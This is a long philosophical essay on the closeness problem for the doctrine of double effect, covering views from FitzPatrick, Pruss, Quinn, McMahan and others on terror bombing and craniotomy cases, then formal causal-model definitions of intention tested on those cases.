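FitzPatrick's discussion of self-defence strengthens this doubt. A woman cuts an attacker on Monday to distract him while she escapes, foreseeing that he will bleed to death on Tuesday. FitzPatrick says that she intends the cut but not the death, since the death is clearly a separate event. He says the same of a surgeon who only needs to scratch or partly fracture a child's skull, if the child later dies of complications. So the death in an ordinary craniotomy counts as intended largely because it is immediate. It is unclear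 what FitzPatrick should say if the child lived for an hour with its skull crushed, and it would be strange if the surgeon's intention depended on the delay.

He could rely on the injury alone, which the surgeon certainly intends. But the traditional ban is on killing, and condemning the surgeon for intending an injury he knows to be fatal would bring the doctrine close to Warren Quinn's proposal to look at how an agent intends to involve the victim.

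In the hysterectomy case, FitzPatrick distinguishes the events by what they happen to rather than when they happen. The removal happens to the uterus and the death happens to the fetus, so these are two events even if they occur together. He compares the removal to pulling out a plank that someone is standing on. The person falls immediately, but removing the plank doesn't constitute the injury.

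Nelkin and Rickless object that this classifies cases without a theory, since a theory needs a definition to support its verdicts on new cases. FitzPatrick denies that any definition is possible and replies that we can tell day from night even though dusk is unclear. His analogy answers only disputes about borderline cases, and the craniotomy is one of the cases the criterion is meant to settle. The two sides dispute whether the tie between what is intended and the harm in that case is constitutive or causal.

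#### Apparent deaths and people inside the target

The terror bomber seems an awkward case for a constitutive criterion, because looking dead does not constitute being dead. The deaths cause the appearance. FitzPatrick first answers, as Delaney and Pruss do, that killing people is how the bomber makes them look dead. But he sees that the bomber can describe his means more narrowly, as only hitting people hard enough to leave them looking dead. FitzPatrick replies that being hit in that way by ordinary lethal bombs is constitutive of being killed.

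This works only if we describe the means by what the bombs actually do to bodies. Bennett's bomber instead describes it by what he needs, bodies that stay inoperative until the war ends. FitzPatrick allows a similar description in the case of Bennett's politician, who intends to disrupt the union for a month and merely foresees its permanent end. He distinguishes the two cases, again largely by timing, because the union collapses for good only later, whereas the bomb's victims die when it hits them.

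This view correctly implies that the tactical bomber does not intend the civilians' deaths, provided that the civilians live next to the factory. FitzPatrick also discusses a bomber who destroys a whole area to kill one militant in it. He argues that obliterating an area constitutes destroying the people living there, as erasing a computer file erases the text it contains, so this bomber intends their deaths. He still thinks terror bombing is typically worse, because only the terror bomber has a use for the victims. By the same reasoning, the death of a cleaner inside the munitions factory might count as intended and that of a cleaner on the pavement outside as a side effect. FitzPatrick calls the similar case of human shields in a bunker complicated and leaves it open.

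FitzPatrick's treatment of areas does count the deaths as intended in one variant. A bomber plans to destroy an evacuated city because the enemy government, watching from afar and unaware of the evacuation, will think that its people have died. He then learns that the people have returned, and he bombs the city anyway. Their presence is useless to him, but he does intend to destroy the city, and FitzPatrick says that this is too close to destroying the people in it. The treatment is harder to apply to Johnston's attackers, who need only a detonation that shows on a screen, because a detonation causes deaths but does not constitute them.

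#### Does intention pass from a thing to what it makes up?

FitzPatrick says that the cavers cannot aim at blowing the man up without aiming at his death, just as an archer cannot aim at a spot on a target without aiming at the target. But what a person intends depends on how she describes things to herself, unlike where an arrow points, which depends on where things are.

Pruss (2020), in *Quinn, Double Effect and closeness*, presses this point with the case of a callous doctor who intends only to rearrange some molecules so that he can remove them from the uterus. The molecules make up a living fetus, but he would have done the same if they had made up a dead one. Pruss argues that intention does not pass from a thing to what it constitutes, because it does not even pass between two descriptions of the *same* thing, as in the case of Marcus, who intended to kill Cicero but not Tully.

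FitzPatrick requires knowledge, and Marcus did not know that Cicero was Tully, so that example alone does not refute FitzPatrick. The doctor does know what the molecules are, but if this knowledge plays no part in explaining what he does, it is hard to see how it can change his intention. FitzPatrick could reply that the doctrine should treat known constitution as if it were intention, but Delaney refused to adopt that kind of special rule.

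### What the plan accomplishes

In his 2006 paper, Pruss keeps the strict, narrow account of intention but revises the doctrine to concern what an action *accomplishes*. An action accomplishes whatever in the world makes the plan a success, under any description. Under his revised principle, an action is intrinsically wrong on account of a basic evil that results from it if and only if it accomplishes that evil. A basic evil is one that is bad in itself, not because of what it leads to.

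The killer at the zoo planned the death of a mammal. The mammal he killed was the zookeeper, so he accomplished the death of a human being, whether or not he cared that the victim was human. The chief executive accomplished a bombing because her subordinate carried out her plan by bombing. The terror bomber accomplishes the deaths because they are his chosen means, while the tactical bomber accomplishes only what causes them.

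Since failed actions accomplish little, Pruss adds that trying to do wrong is also wrong. This covers the bomber whose victims escape unseen into shelters. On this view, ignorance can excuse the agent but does not make the act right. If a man gasses the noisy animal next door, sincerely believing it is a rat, and it is in fact his neighbour, he does wrong by killing her. If his mistake was innocent, he is not to blame for killing her, though he may still have been reckless.

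The hardest case for this account is still throwing a bystander in front of a runaway trolley, because the thrower accomplishes only the impact and not the death. To condemn the throw, Pruss proposes a second rule that it is typically wrong to accomplish the grave endangerment of an innocent person who has not consented. The thrower accomplishes the danger, while someone who diverts the trolley accomplishes only a change of track, which is dangerous because a person happens to be there.

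The craniotomy appears to have the same structure as the throw. Pruss mentions decapitation as a cause of death that is evil in itself, and crushing a skull might be another. If so, the revised principle forbids the surgeon's act outright. Otherwise only the rule about danger applies, and that rule allows exceptions. So Pruss can explain why the surgeon's act is at least suspect, but this would not satisfy a defender of the absolute ban.

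The account also needs a way to decide which things in the world are identical, which Pruss leaves for future work. He suggests that a pilot who sets his bombsight by the civilians accomplishes the *nearness* of the explosion to them, which would fit Delaney's verdict on the infrared pilot. It is less clear whether Johnston's attackers accomplish nearness to the town or only an explosion that the enemy believes is near one.

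Some philosophers hold that a person is distinct from the human animal whose body she shares. On that view, someone could accomplish the animal's death without accomplishing the person's. Pruss replies that such a killer is clearly a murderer, and he takes this as an argument against the metaphysics. He may well be right, but his reply uses a moral verdict to decide which deaths are identical, when identity was supposed to support the verdict. Delaney's complaint about backsolving then applies to events instead of intentions.

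### Is aiming at harm what matters?

Nelkin and Rickless trace the trouble to an assumption they find behind all the solutions they examine, namely that the wrong lies in aiming at evil. If "evil" means something morally wrong, the explanation is circular. If it means something bad for someone, people often aim at it permissibly, as when a surgeon amputates a limb to save the patient's life (the Stanford Encyclopedia's example). A defender can restrict the rule to harms that the victim neither consents to nor benefits from, but must then explain why aiming at *those* harms is worse than foreseeing them.

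Stuchlik has defended the doctrine in *The Closeness Problem for Double Effect* (2017), a direct reply to Nelkin and Rickless, and later in a book, *Intention and Wrongdoing*. According to John Schwenkler's review of the book, Stuchlik keeps intention fine-grained and denies that this excuses the terror bomber. He argues that intentional harm is wrong because it expresses a malevolent desire and departs from solidarity with other people. Schwenkler had considered the closeness problem extremely serious but came away thinking it "most likely spurious", whereas Lee still finds an unsolved dilemma in it. Schwenkler was less persuaded by the appeal to solidarity. He objects that the reason not to kill noncombatants intentionally is that they are innocent people, not that killing them would fall short of a standard.

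## Views that do without closeness

The terror bomber claims that he intended the civilians only to seem dead. Warren Quinn argued that even if this is true, it does not help the bomber's case, because he still intends to use those people in a way that kills them.

### Using people without aiming at their harm

In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) replaced the contrast between intended and foreseen harm with one between direct and indirect agency. Harmful agency is direct if the agent deliberately involves people in something to further his purpose through their involvement, and they are harmed at least partly by that involvement. It is indirect if he does not intend to involve them in this way, or if the involvement he intends does not contribute to their harm. Other things being equal, direct agency needs a stronger justification than equally harmful indirect agency,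 but it is not absolutely prohibited.

The definition applies to the terror bomber as follows, even if Bennett is right about how little he needs:

1. The bomber intends the blast to strike the civilians, since this is how he has chosen to make them look dead.
2. He intends this because of what it does for him. The enemy government will surrender because these people have been in the blast.
3. The blast kills them, so harm comes to them from the involvement he intended.

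No step of this argument relies on the terror bomber intending his victims' deaths, or on the deaths being close to anything he does intend. For the tactical bomber, the argument fails at the first step. He does not intend the blast to strike anyone, since empty houses beside the factory would suit him just as well. Likewise, the surgeon who performs a craniotomy intends to crush the child's skull, while the surgeon who removes a cancerous uterus intends nothing for the fetus. In a causal graph, Quinn would check whether the victims' involvement lies on the path to the agent's goal, regardless of where the modeller had put "deaths".

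Quinn worded the definition loosely to cover a case he attributed to David Lewis, which closely resembles Johnston's. Enemy leaders watching from far away will believe that a city has been destroyed when they see bombs explode over it, an instant before the blast reaches anyone. The bomber's plan therefore doesn't require any physical effect on the civilians. Quinn replied that the bomber still aims to explode bombs near them, and so to involve them in something.

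It isn't clear that the bomber needs to involve the civilians, since an empty target that the enemy took to be full would serve him equally well, as in Johnston's case. Fischer and colleagues support this objection with a variant in which an optical illusion convinces the leaders. The plane's automated final approach produces the illusion, and the same irreversible process then releases the bombs. Quinn must say either that the bomber has involved the civilians in an illusion about themselves, which leaves "involvement" with almost no content, or that his agency is indirect. Yet this raid seems no easier to justify than the one in Lewis's case.

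Quinn defended the stricter standard on broadly Kantian grounds: if people can serve a goal only at the cost of their lives, bodily integrity or freedom, they ought to serve it only voluntarily. A direct agent harms his victims and also presumes that they are available for his purposes. Fischer and colleagues object that the tactical bomber's victims have not consented either. They haven't, but Quinn's complaint was about conscripting victims into a plan, which the tactical bomber does not do. Reibetanz (1998) raises the more awkward objection that people can do seemingly permissible things for the very reasons Quinn finds offensive. If acting for those reasons is always wrong, his rationale condemns some of the actions that double effect was supposed to allow.

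The new distinction also changes what the doctrine explains. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the soldier who throws himself on a grenade directly involves himself in the protective action, so his death no longer counts as a side effect. Quinn can answer that the soldier volunteers, but an attacker killed with a flame-thrower does not, so we need some other reason why killing him is permissible.

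### Jack, Sam and the bomber who missed

Fischer and colleagues argue that Quinn drew the line between direct and indirect agency in the wrong place. In their main example, Jack wants to ask Mary out in the library but would feel awkward with Sam there. He invents a story about music at a coffeehouse, and Sam drives off to hear it and dies in a collision with a drunk driver. Jack deliberately involved Sam in something because Sam's absence suited him, and Sam died as a result. Jack also violated Sam's right not to be deceived, which matters because Quinn applied the stricter standard only to acts that violate a right. Jack's agency is therefore direct on Quinn's account, although he was hardly aiming at evil.

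Quinn could reply that double effect concerns only harms the agent foresees. Fischer and colleagues therefore change the story so that Jack knows drunk drivers are racing nearby and expects one of them to kill Sam. They argue that Sam's death is as useless to Jack as the neighbours' deaths are to the tactical bomber, yet Jack's agency is still direct under Quinn's definition. They do not suggest that Jack acts permissibly.

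An obvious repair is to require that the harm come from the same aspect of the involvement that serves the agent. Jack needs Sam out of the library, and being out of the library is harmless. The drive is what kills Sam, and Jack could have got him out in many other ways. So under this repair, Jack's agency counts as indirect.

But the terror bomber can use the same defence. He needs the civilians only to seem dead, which is also harmless. Killing them is his way of producing that appearance, and he might have used special effects instead. If we count his chosen way of producing the appearance as part of what serves him, we must do the same for Jack's chosen way of emptying the library. Both agents are direct if a loose connection is enough, and indirect if the connection must be tight. To separate them, Quinn would have to say how tight it must be, which is the closeness problem again.

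This dilemma depends on the claim that Jack should be classed with the tactical bomber, which is doubtful if Jack expects the crash. Unlike the tactical bomber, who has no use for the neighbours, Jack has a use for Sam and pursues it by sending him on a drive that Jack expects to be fatal. Quinn could keep the loose connection, accept that Jack's agency is direct, and do without closeness here.

A stronger objection is the case of a terror bomber who aims at a school but hits a hospital. He intended nothing for the patients, and what he intended for the pupils did not happen, so his agency is indirect. It would have been direct if he had hit the school. The view therefore implies that bad aim makes a terror raid easier to justify, which is hard to believe.

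A victim's mistake can have the same effect. Suppose we send Mary, who knows nothing of the danger, to carry a bomb away from some valuable books, and it explodes and kills her. Our agency is direct. Suppose instead that we send her to put the books in a steel case, foreseeing that the bomb beside them will kill her, but she forgets her instructions and is killed carrying the bomb away. Our agency is now indirect, but only because she forgot and so never did what we intended.

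Fischer and colleagues add a version in which we carry the bomb to the table where Mary is working and leave it there. Our agency is indirect because we have no use for her, but this seems just as bad as sending her to fetch the bomb. This comparison is weaker evidence against Quinn, because saving books comes nowhere near justifying a death. When neither act has any serious justification, we can hardly expect to notice that one needs more justification than the other.

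### Judging by the plan

The case of the bomber who missed suggests a simple correction: asking what the agent planned to do to people rather than what happened to them. McMahan made this correction in what he called a friendly revision of Quinn. He also dropped Quinn's restriction to acts that violate a right.

Quinn had a good reason for that restriction. Summoning someone for jury duty involves her in other people's purposes and restricts her liberty. Or suppose you ignore a one-in-a-million chance of lightning and ask your wealthy uncle to go out in the rain to roll up your car windows, and lightning kills him. Both acts would be harmful direct agency without the restriction, but under it neither is objectionable, because neither violates anyone's rights.

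McMahan then changes only the motive. You send your uncle out hoping that lightning will kill him, so that you can inherit his fortune. The errand and the risk are the same, so if the request violated no right before, it violates none now. Quinn holds that intention only magnifies the wrong of violating a right that exists regardless of intention, so he cannot say that the second errand is worse. McMahan thinks the change of intention transforms the morality of the act.

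His other example concerns failing to help. A passer-by could save an accident victim at a one-in-ten-thousand risk of catching a fatal disease. She would accept the risk, but she sees that the victim carries an organ donor's card and lets him die so that two friends can have his organs. Someone who walked away because of the risk would do nothing wrong, which suggests that the victim has no right to be saved. If so, Quinn must treat the two refusals alike.

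In McMahan's version, the stricter standard applies when an agent intends to affect or involve someone in her plans and also strictly intends at least one of the following:

- an effect on the person that is bad in itself;
- an effect that the agent believes is bad for the person under another description;
- an effect that the agent believes is enough, in the circumstances, to cause significant harm or make it highly probable.

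The last condition covers the terror bomber, even if he misses, because he believes that having bombs land on people is enough to kill or injure them. The nephew who hopes for lightning intends to expose his uncle to a risk of death, which McMahan counts as bad in itself. The killer at the zoo would fall under the second condition, since he knows that the mammal he is shooting is a man.

McMahan's last condition resembles the test of certainty that Bennett rejected, but it applies only to effects that the agent intends to have on people. A tactical bomber may be certain that people on the ground will die without intending any effect on them. This is an advantage over accounts that extend intention to cover whatever is inevitable. The condition doesn't help with the bomber who relies on an optical illusion, because he intends no effect on the civilians either.

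McMahan allows for "nullifiers", facts that cancel the usual importance of intention. They include a person's consent, her duty to do what we intend for her (as in jury service), and her lack of moral innocence. On this view, the person with the flame-thrower engages in direct agency, but her attacker's guilt can make it permissible. Followers of Aquinas, who prohibit intended killing in self-defence, cannot accept this explanation.

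Nelkin and Rickless (2014), in *Three Cheers for Double Effect*, also build on Quinn. They compare direct and indirect agency only where achieving a good requires harming someone, the agent foresees the harm, and no lesser harm would be enough. This excludes the cases of Jack, who could have sent Sam somewhere safe, and of the people saving the books, who could have used a robot. Nelkin and Rickless also defend an independent right against being used in this way, whereas the right Quinn defends exists only where other rights do. An independent right could explain what the passer-by who wants the organs does wrong.

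Victor Tadros, who wrote the 2015 article *Wrongful Intentions without Closeness*, also puts use at the centre. According to Walen's *Wrongdoing Without Motives*, Tadros's book *The Ends of Harm* relies on a means principle, which forbids using other people as a means, with limited exceptions. Using someone in this sense means forming a plan or intention in which that person serves as a tool for one's ends. The terror bomber does this whether he needs corpses or only the appearance of them, so we can condemn him under the principle without settling which he intends. Walen agrees that there is a problem about using people but denies that the wrong lies in the agent's motives.

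### Accepting the strict result

The most consistent defenders of strict intention do not try to recover every traditional verdict. In *“Direct” and “Indirect”*, Finnis, Grisez and Boyle (2001) hold that a surgeon can perform a craniotomy without intending to kill the child, because he chooses to change the size of the skull so that the child can pass and accepts the death as a side effect.

They support this with ordinary cases. A farmer castrates his calves to make them fat and manageable. This also sterilises them, but he has no use for their sterility and does not intend it, although his movements would be the same if he did. A woman with an uncontrollable stutter gives evidence at her brother's trial. Her stuttering is part of her performance throughout, but she does not intend it. So a side effect can be part of the intended act, not only a later event that the act brings about.

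Finnis and colleagues allow, however, that an agent can intend more than his goal requires. A spy pushes his house guest off a cliff to stop her revealing his treason, and checks that she is dead. He needs only her silence, but they say that he intends her death, because he chose to kill her. On this view, the spy differs from the surgeon in the proposal he adopts, so the verdict depends on how each frames his plan. A surgeon who thought of himself as killing the child to save the mother would presumably intend the death, even if he made the same movements.

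Finnis and colleagues also reject the causal reading that Catholic manuals of moral theology had adopted for the doctrine's third condition. They call it a mistake because, when a soldier throws himself on a grenade, the destruction of his body causes his comrades' rescue but is not his chosen means.

Porter (1996), in *“Direct” and “Indirect” in Grisez's Moral Theory*, objected that Grisez used traditional language to express nontraditional views. She thought we identify actions through wider contexts of meaning, including normal causal relationships and cultural practices. Finnis and colleagues reply that societies classify behaviour for many reasons unrelated to morality, often without considering the agent's point of view. Porter is right that Grisez departed from tradition, and he did not hide it. Koons and O'Brien quote his remark that "indirect killing covers more cases than has generally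 been supposed". They also note that his conception of direct and indirect action closely matches the one Judith Jarvis Thomson used to defend abortion, which Grisez firmly opposed.

An unintended killing can still be seriously wrong on this view, but for other reasons. Finnis and colleagues describe a hospital doctor whose patient will die unless he gives her her medication by midnight, but who leaves to close a lucrative business deal. He does not intend her death. They consider him guilty of manslaughter through gross negligence, which they say may well be a worse sin than a shopkeeper's intentional killing of a mobster who is extorting money from her. Much depends on why the agent accepts the risk. A man who drives home woozy to save the price of a cab endangers other people without good reason, but he may be justified in taking the same risk to get someone with a heart attack to hospital.

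Norms of this kind can permit an act in one situation and forbid it in another, so a craniotomy may sometimes be permissible if it falls under them and not under the absolute ban on intentional killing. These norms are less help in distinguishing the two bombers, who cause the same deaths for the same victory. To condemn only the terror bomber, Finnis and colleagues would have to say that his proposal, like the spy's, is to kill.

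### Does intention settle permissibility?

Thomson and T. M. Scanlon go further and deny that an agent's intentions generally determine whether an act is permissible. If they are right, the closeness problem may still matter when we judge a person's character, but it cannot determine what anyone may do. McMahan (2009) answers their main arguments in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*.

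Thomson imagines a pilot asking whether he may bomb a military facility next to a children's hospital. She says it would be very odd to tell him that it depends on what he would intend, as if he should look inward to find out. McMahan agrees that people don't decide what is permissible by inspecting their intentions, since a conscientious person usually forms an intention only after settling that question. But a terror bomber may already have a reason for bombing, and we can sensibly tell him not to act on that reason. FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, argues that the objection misunderstands the role of intention in double effect, and restates the doctrine using the distinction between types of act and particular instances.

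Thomson's other example is Alfred, who buys what he thinks is poison to hasten his sick wife's death, but which is actually the only cure for her illness. Thomson says that surely he may give it to her, although he would be doing so to kill her. McMahan replies that Alfred may give it to her, but may not do so with the intention of killing her. He admits that Alfred's false belief complicates the case, because an act can be permissible relative to the facts but impermissible relative to what the agent believes.

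This does not oblige us to stop Alfred. If the cure is so expensive that he has no duty to give it up, McMahan thinks we should encourage him to go ahead despite his mistake. We have much less reason to prevent other people's wrongful intentions than to prevent harm. For the same reason, a commander may send a skilled pilot who wants to kill the children in the hospital if the only alternative is a well-intentioned pilot who would probably miss the facility.

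Scanlon objects that permissibility applies only to options we can choose between, and we can't choose what to see as a reason. McMahan answers with the case of someone who could easily save a stranger but is completely indifferent to her. The stranger's need is the only reason he has to act, and he does not see its force. By Scanlon's argument, he can't choose to save her, so letting her die can't be impermissible, which is absurd.

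Anyone who sets intention aside must also explain why terror bombing is worse than tactical bombing. Bennett accepted that a terror bomber's act might be "morally all right" under the same restrictions as a tactical bomber's. Scanlon instead proposes that killing innocent people is prohibited unless the act brings a military advantage, such as destroying weapons, and the harm is proportionate and as small as possible. He does not count creating terror as a military advantage.

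McMahan objects that a military advantage justifies killing only because it helps to achieve a just cause. He imagines an enemy state that holds regular referendums on its unjust war and surrenders automatically if support falls below a certain level. A bomber kills enough supporters to end the war. He spreads no terror, and the killing leads directly to victory. If Scanlon's account permits killing innocent people as a by-product of a morally neutral step towards victory, McMahan sees no reason why it should forbid killing them as the step itself, though most people would condemn this raid.

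Scanlon could reply that the two raids differ in causation rather than intention, because the killing causes the victory in this raid but not in the tactical one. McMahan doubts that causation alone can matter so much. Suppose a tactical bomber destroys a factory, and the enemy surrenders from horror at the civilian deaths before the shortage of weapons has any effect. The deaths cause the victory, but that hardly makes the raid impermissible. McMahan credits Tadros with a further argument. If the causal pattern mattered by itself, it should be better for a falling asteroid to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one than to save the five by knocking a man into the trolley's path. But neither seems better.

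These replies give good reason to keep intention in the account, but they do not provide a theory of what people intend. The bomber in the referendum case could say that he wanted only to reduce the number of supporters and would have been just as pleased if they had emigrated. To answer him, McMahan needs something like his own revision of Quinn, on which it is enough that the bomber intends to do something to those people that he believes will kill them.

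## Counterfactual tests of intention and the variables they run on

We can test what the bomber in the referendum case intended by changing a single fact and asking whether he would still have flown. Bennett did this when he imagined each pilot believing that nobody would die, as did Hart when he pointed out that the mother would be just as safe if the child survived. Computer scientists have since turned this kind of reasoning into definitions that apply to an agent whose causal model and utilities are known. No definition is generally accepted, and *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls agreement on one an open problem. It also mentions that a well-known book on multiagent systems describes the attempt as "the road to hell".

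### Removing an outcome or guaranteeing it

Under the *removal test*, an agent intends an outcome if her plan would fail without it, with everything else held fixed except what the outcome itself brings about. Under the *guarantee test*, she intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for her were the outcome certain to happen anyway.

Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015) use the removal test in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*. They draw the agent's decision as a causal graph and find the policy with the highest expected utility. They then delete one or more outcomes and find the best policy again. The agent intended those outcomes if the best policy changes and deleting only some of them would not have changed it.

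Suppose a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can throw a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one. Saving the five is worth 5 and the one death costs 1. If we delete the death, throwing the switch is still the best policy, so the agent does not intend the death. If we delete what happens to the five, she has no reason to touch the switch. (Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues attach a small cost to acting, so that an agent with nothing to gain does nothing.)

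It isn't obvious what deleting an outcome means for the events that depend on it. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, finds this part of the definition slightly ambiguous and rewords it so that the outcome must take some value other than the one the agent foresaw, and its effects then follow from that value in the usual way.

Compagno (2024), in *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models*, proposes testing intentions by removing an effect in real life and seeing whether the behaviour continues. To find out whether athletes train in order to win medals, we could ban some of them from competitions and see whether they keep training. This is harder when one effect leads to another. If people get fit by losing weight, stopping them from losing weight also stops them from getting fit, so we can't tell which they wanted. Compagno suggests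 blocking the later effect instead, for example with a diet that lets people lose weight but leaves them unfit. If they stop training, they were doing it to get fit.

Ward and colleagues illustrate the guarantee test with Alice, who waters her plants. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends to make them grow. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* applies this test to the design of algorithms and counts an outcome as intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's structure.

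The two tests agree about an ordinary means. A plan fails without its means, and someone who gets the means without acting has no need to carry out the plan.

### Intending to affect a variable

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, state the guarantee test for structural causal models. Their agent has probabilities for the situations she thinks possible and a utility for each complete way that things could turn out. She intends to affect a set of variables *O* by doing *a* if *O* is all or part of some set *O′* that meets two conditions:

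1. If the variables in *O′* were fixed at the values that *a* would give them, some action in a reference set would have at least as much expected utility as *a*.
2. No smaller part of *O′* would be enough to make this true.

The set *O′* can be larger than *O* because people sometimes act for several reasons. Suppose Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella will have lunch, and each death is worth 50 to him. If Rufus were certain to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. He loses his reason to plant the bomb only if both deaths are certain anyway, so he intends to affect both. If instead he gains 100 from Rufus's death and nothing from Sibella's, guaranteeing Rufus's death is enough to remove that reason. The second condition, minimality, then prevents Sibella's death from counting as intended merely because it accompanies Rufus's.

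The reference set contains the actions with which we compare the agent's choice, and changing it can change the verdict on what the agent intends. Daniel, a philanthropist, values each school and each clinic at 1. One programme would support five schools and four clinics, another would support two schools and five clinics, and each has overheads of 1. He picks the first, which is worth 8. If the five schools were certain anyway, the second programme would be worth 9, and he would do better to switch to it. If the four clinics were guaranteed instead, he would not switch. So if the reference set includes the second programme, he intends to affect only the schools, which seems wrong. If it contains only doing nothing, he intends to affect both.

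The choice also matters for the bomber. If we compared his raid only with a raid that had more drawbacks but would kill the same people, guaranteeing their deaths would not make the alternative better, so he would not count as intending the deaths, no matter how much he needed them. The comparison has to include an action that spares them, most obviously not bombing.

An agent can intend to affect a variable without intending the value it ends up with. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies during the operation, she did not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that an agent intends to bring about a particular value only if it is the best for her of all the values she thinks her action might produce.

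### Particular outcomes in particular settings

Ward and colleagues object that this addition is too demanding. They describe a recommender system that earns a reward when a user keeps watching. Users sometimes fall asleep with the app running, which the system cannot influence. Suppose this outcome earns the highest reward. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the system intends only the viewing that happens while the user is asleep. It does not intend the viewing it actually causes, because that earns only the second-highest reward.

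Their own definition guarantees particular outcomes in particular settings, where a setting is one complete assignment of values to the background factors. An agent with policy π intentionally causes the outcomes of the variables *O* in setting *e* if three conditions hold:

1. There is a set of variables *Y* that includes *O*, and each variable in *Y* has its own set of settings. For the variables in *O*, these sets include *e*. Call the whole collection of settings *W*.
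2. The reference set contains an alternative policy π̂ such that

   expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π̂ with *Y* fixed, in *W*, as π would have left it.

3. *Y* and its sets of settings are subset-minimal, meaning that the inequality fails if we leave out any of the variables or settings.

The left side of the inequality is what the agent expects from the policy it follows, π. The right side is what it would expect from the alternative policy, π̂, if each variable in *Y* kept the value that π would have given it. Each variable keeps that value only in the settings chosen for it, and responds to π̂ as usual in all others.

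In one of their examples, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance and knows that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If the insurance money were certain anyway, leaving the garage alone would be at least as good for him, so he intends to cause the payment. If the destruction of the car were certain, he would still want to start the fire. Guaranteeing both would also satisfy the inequality, but only because guaranteeing the payment does so by itself, so subset-minimality leaves the car out.

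The settings matter when the outcome an agent wants can also happen by chance. Suppose a spy sends false signals to lure enemy submarines into a minefield. Sometimes a signal does not get through, but a submarine picks a direction at random and sails into the mines anyway. The spy intentionally causes the sinkings that follow from his signals but not the accidental ones. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if, in its own model, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome. They also prove that a directed path must lead from the decision through the outcome to the agent's utility, which is the same condition as for an instrumental control incentive.

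### The terror raid in three graphs

These definitions give exact answers once somebody has supplied a graph. Suppose that bombing costs the terror bomber 1, and that the enemy's belief that its civilians have died is worth 10 to him. Bombing is then worth 9 and refraining is worth nothing. Here are three graphs of the same raid:

```
chain:    bomb → deaths → belief

fork:     bomb → wrecked bodies → belief
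                 wrecked bodies → deaths

merged:   bomb → wrecked, dead bodies → belief
```

In the chain, if the deaths were certain anyway, the belief would follow without a raid. Refraining would be worth 10, which is more than 9, so the bomber intends the deaths.

In the fork, guaranteeing the deaths does not produce the belief, because the enemy reacts only to the wrecked bodies. Refraining would still be worth 0, so the bomber does not intend the deaths. He does intend the wrecked bodies, because refraining would be worth 10 if they were guaranteed. Guaranteeing both would also make refraining worth 10, but guaranteeing the wrecked bodies is enough, so minimality excludes the deaths.

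In the merged graph, one variable covers both the wrecking of the bodies and the deaths. If that outcome is guaranteed, refraining is worth 10, so the bomber again counts as intending the harm.

| Graph | What we guarantee | Value of refraining (bombing is worth 9) | Does he intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Deaths | 10 | Yes |
| Fork | Deaths | 0 | No |
| Fork | Wrecked bodies | 10 | Yes |
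| Merged | Wrecked, dead bodies | 10 | Yes |

The removal test gives the same answers. Without the deaths, bombing is worth −1 in the chain, so the bomber stays at home, but it is still worth 9 in the fork.

Regret makes no difference either. If the bomber hates killing, and the deaths lower the value of an outcome to him by 4, bombing is worth 5. Guaranteeing the deaths then makes refraining worth 6 in the chain and −4 in the fork, so both verdicts stand. This fits the doctrine of double effect, which does not excuse a terror bomber for being reluctant.

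In the fork, an intervention sets "deaths" and leaves the bodies as they would have been without a raid, so the enemy notices nothing and the terror bomber still flies. This verdict may seem wrong because we probably imagine the civilians dying of something the enemy would notice, such as an epidemic, in which case the bomber would not bother to fly. The calculation gives the same result if "wrecked" means only what Bennett meant by "inoperative", even though people cannot then be dead while their bodies are in working order.

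The three graphs have the same bombs, victims and utilities, but each modeller gets from the guarantee test the answer he started with, because that answer determines which graph he draws. A modeller who agrees with Delaney and Pruss that the bomber makes people look dead by killing them will draw the chain. One who agrees with Bennett that the bomber needs only inoperative bodies will draw the fork. One who thinks the bodies and the deaths are too close to separate will merge them.

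### The surgeons and the tactical bomber

We can treat the craniotomy in the same way, with the mother's survival worth 10 and the operation costing 1:

```
fork:     operate → narrower skull → mother's survival
                    narrower skull → child's death

merged:   operate → crushed skull and dead child → mother's survival
```

In the fork, suppose the surgeon does not operate but the child is certain to die anyway. The skull is still too wide, so the mother dies and refraining is worth 0. The surgeon therefore does not intend the child's death. He does intend the narrower skull, because refraining would be worth 10 if the skull were certain to narrow anyway. In the merged graph, he intends the whole compound, including the death.

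A causal chain running through the child's death would be hard to defend here, since a child who died with its skull intact would still be stuck. The disputes about the surgeon and the terror bomber are both about whether to split or merge variables, but the one about the terror bomber is also about which variable a causal arrow starts from.

The hysterectomy gives the same pair of results. If the removal of the uterus and the death of the fetus are separate variables, the surgeon intends only the removal, and if they are one variable, she intends both. To get the traditional verdicts, that the craniotomy is forbidden and the hysterectomy is allowed, a modeller has to merge the variables for the craniotomy and separate them for the hysterectomy, but the definitions give no reason to treat the two operations differently.

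Merging variables can also lead to condemning the tactical bomber. His graph normally has one arrow from the explosion to the weaker enemy and another from the explosion to the deaths. If a modeller replaces "explosion" and "deaths" with the single variable "lethal explosion", guaranteeing that variable makes the raid unnecessary, so he counts as intending the deaths. Pruss found this problem of counting events too coarsely in Bennett, and the formal definitions do not rule it out. They can be used to identify which variables an agent intends to affect only after someone has decided which harms to list separately from the means, and the closeness problem is about how to make that decision.

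### Do the definitions' authors see the problem?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that intention is "very much model dependent" and depends on the choice of variables. Their example is the loop trolley case, in which the side track curves back to the main track, so a diverted trolley will still hit the five people unless the body of the one person on the loop stops it. The agent who throws the switch intends the hit but not the death if the model has separate variables for "the trolley hits him" and "he dies", but intends the death too if a single variable covers both.

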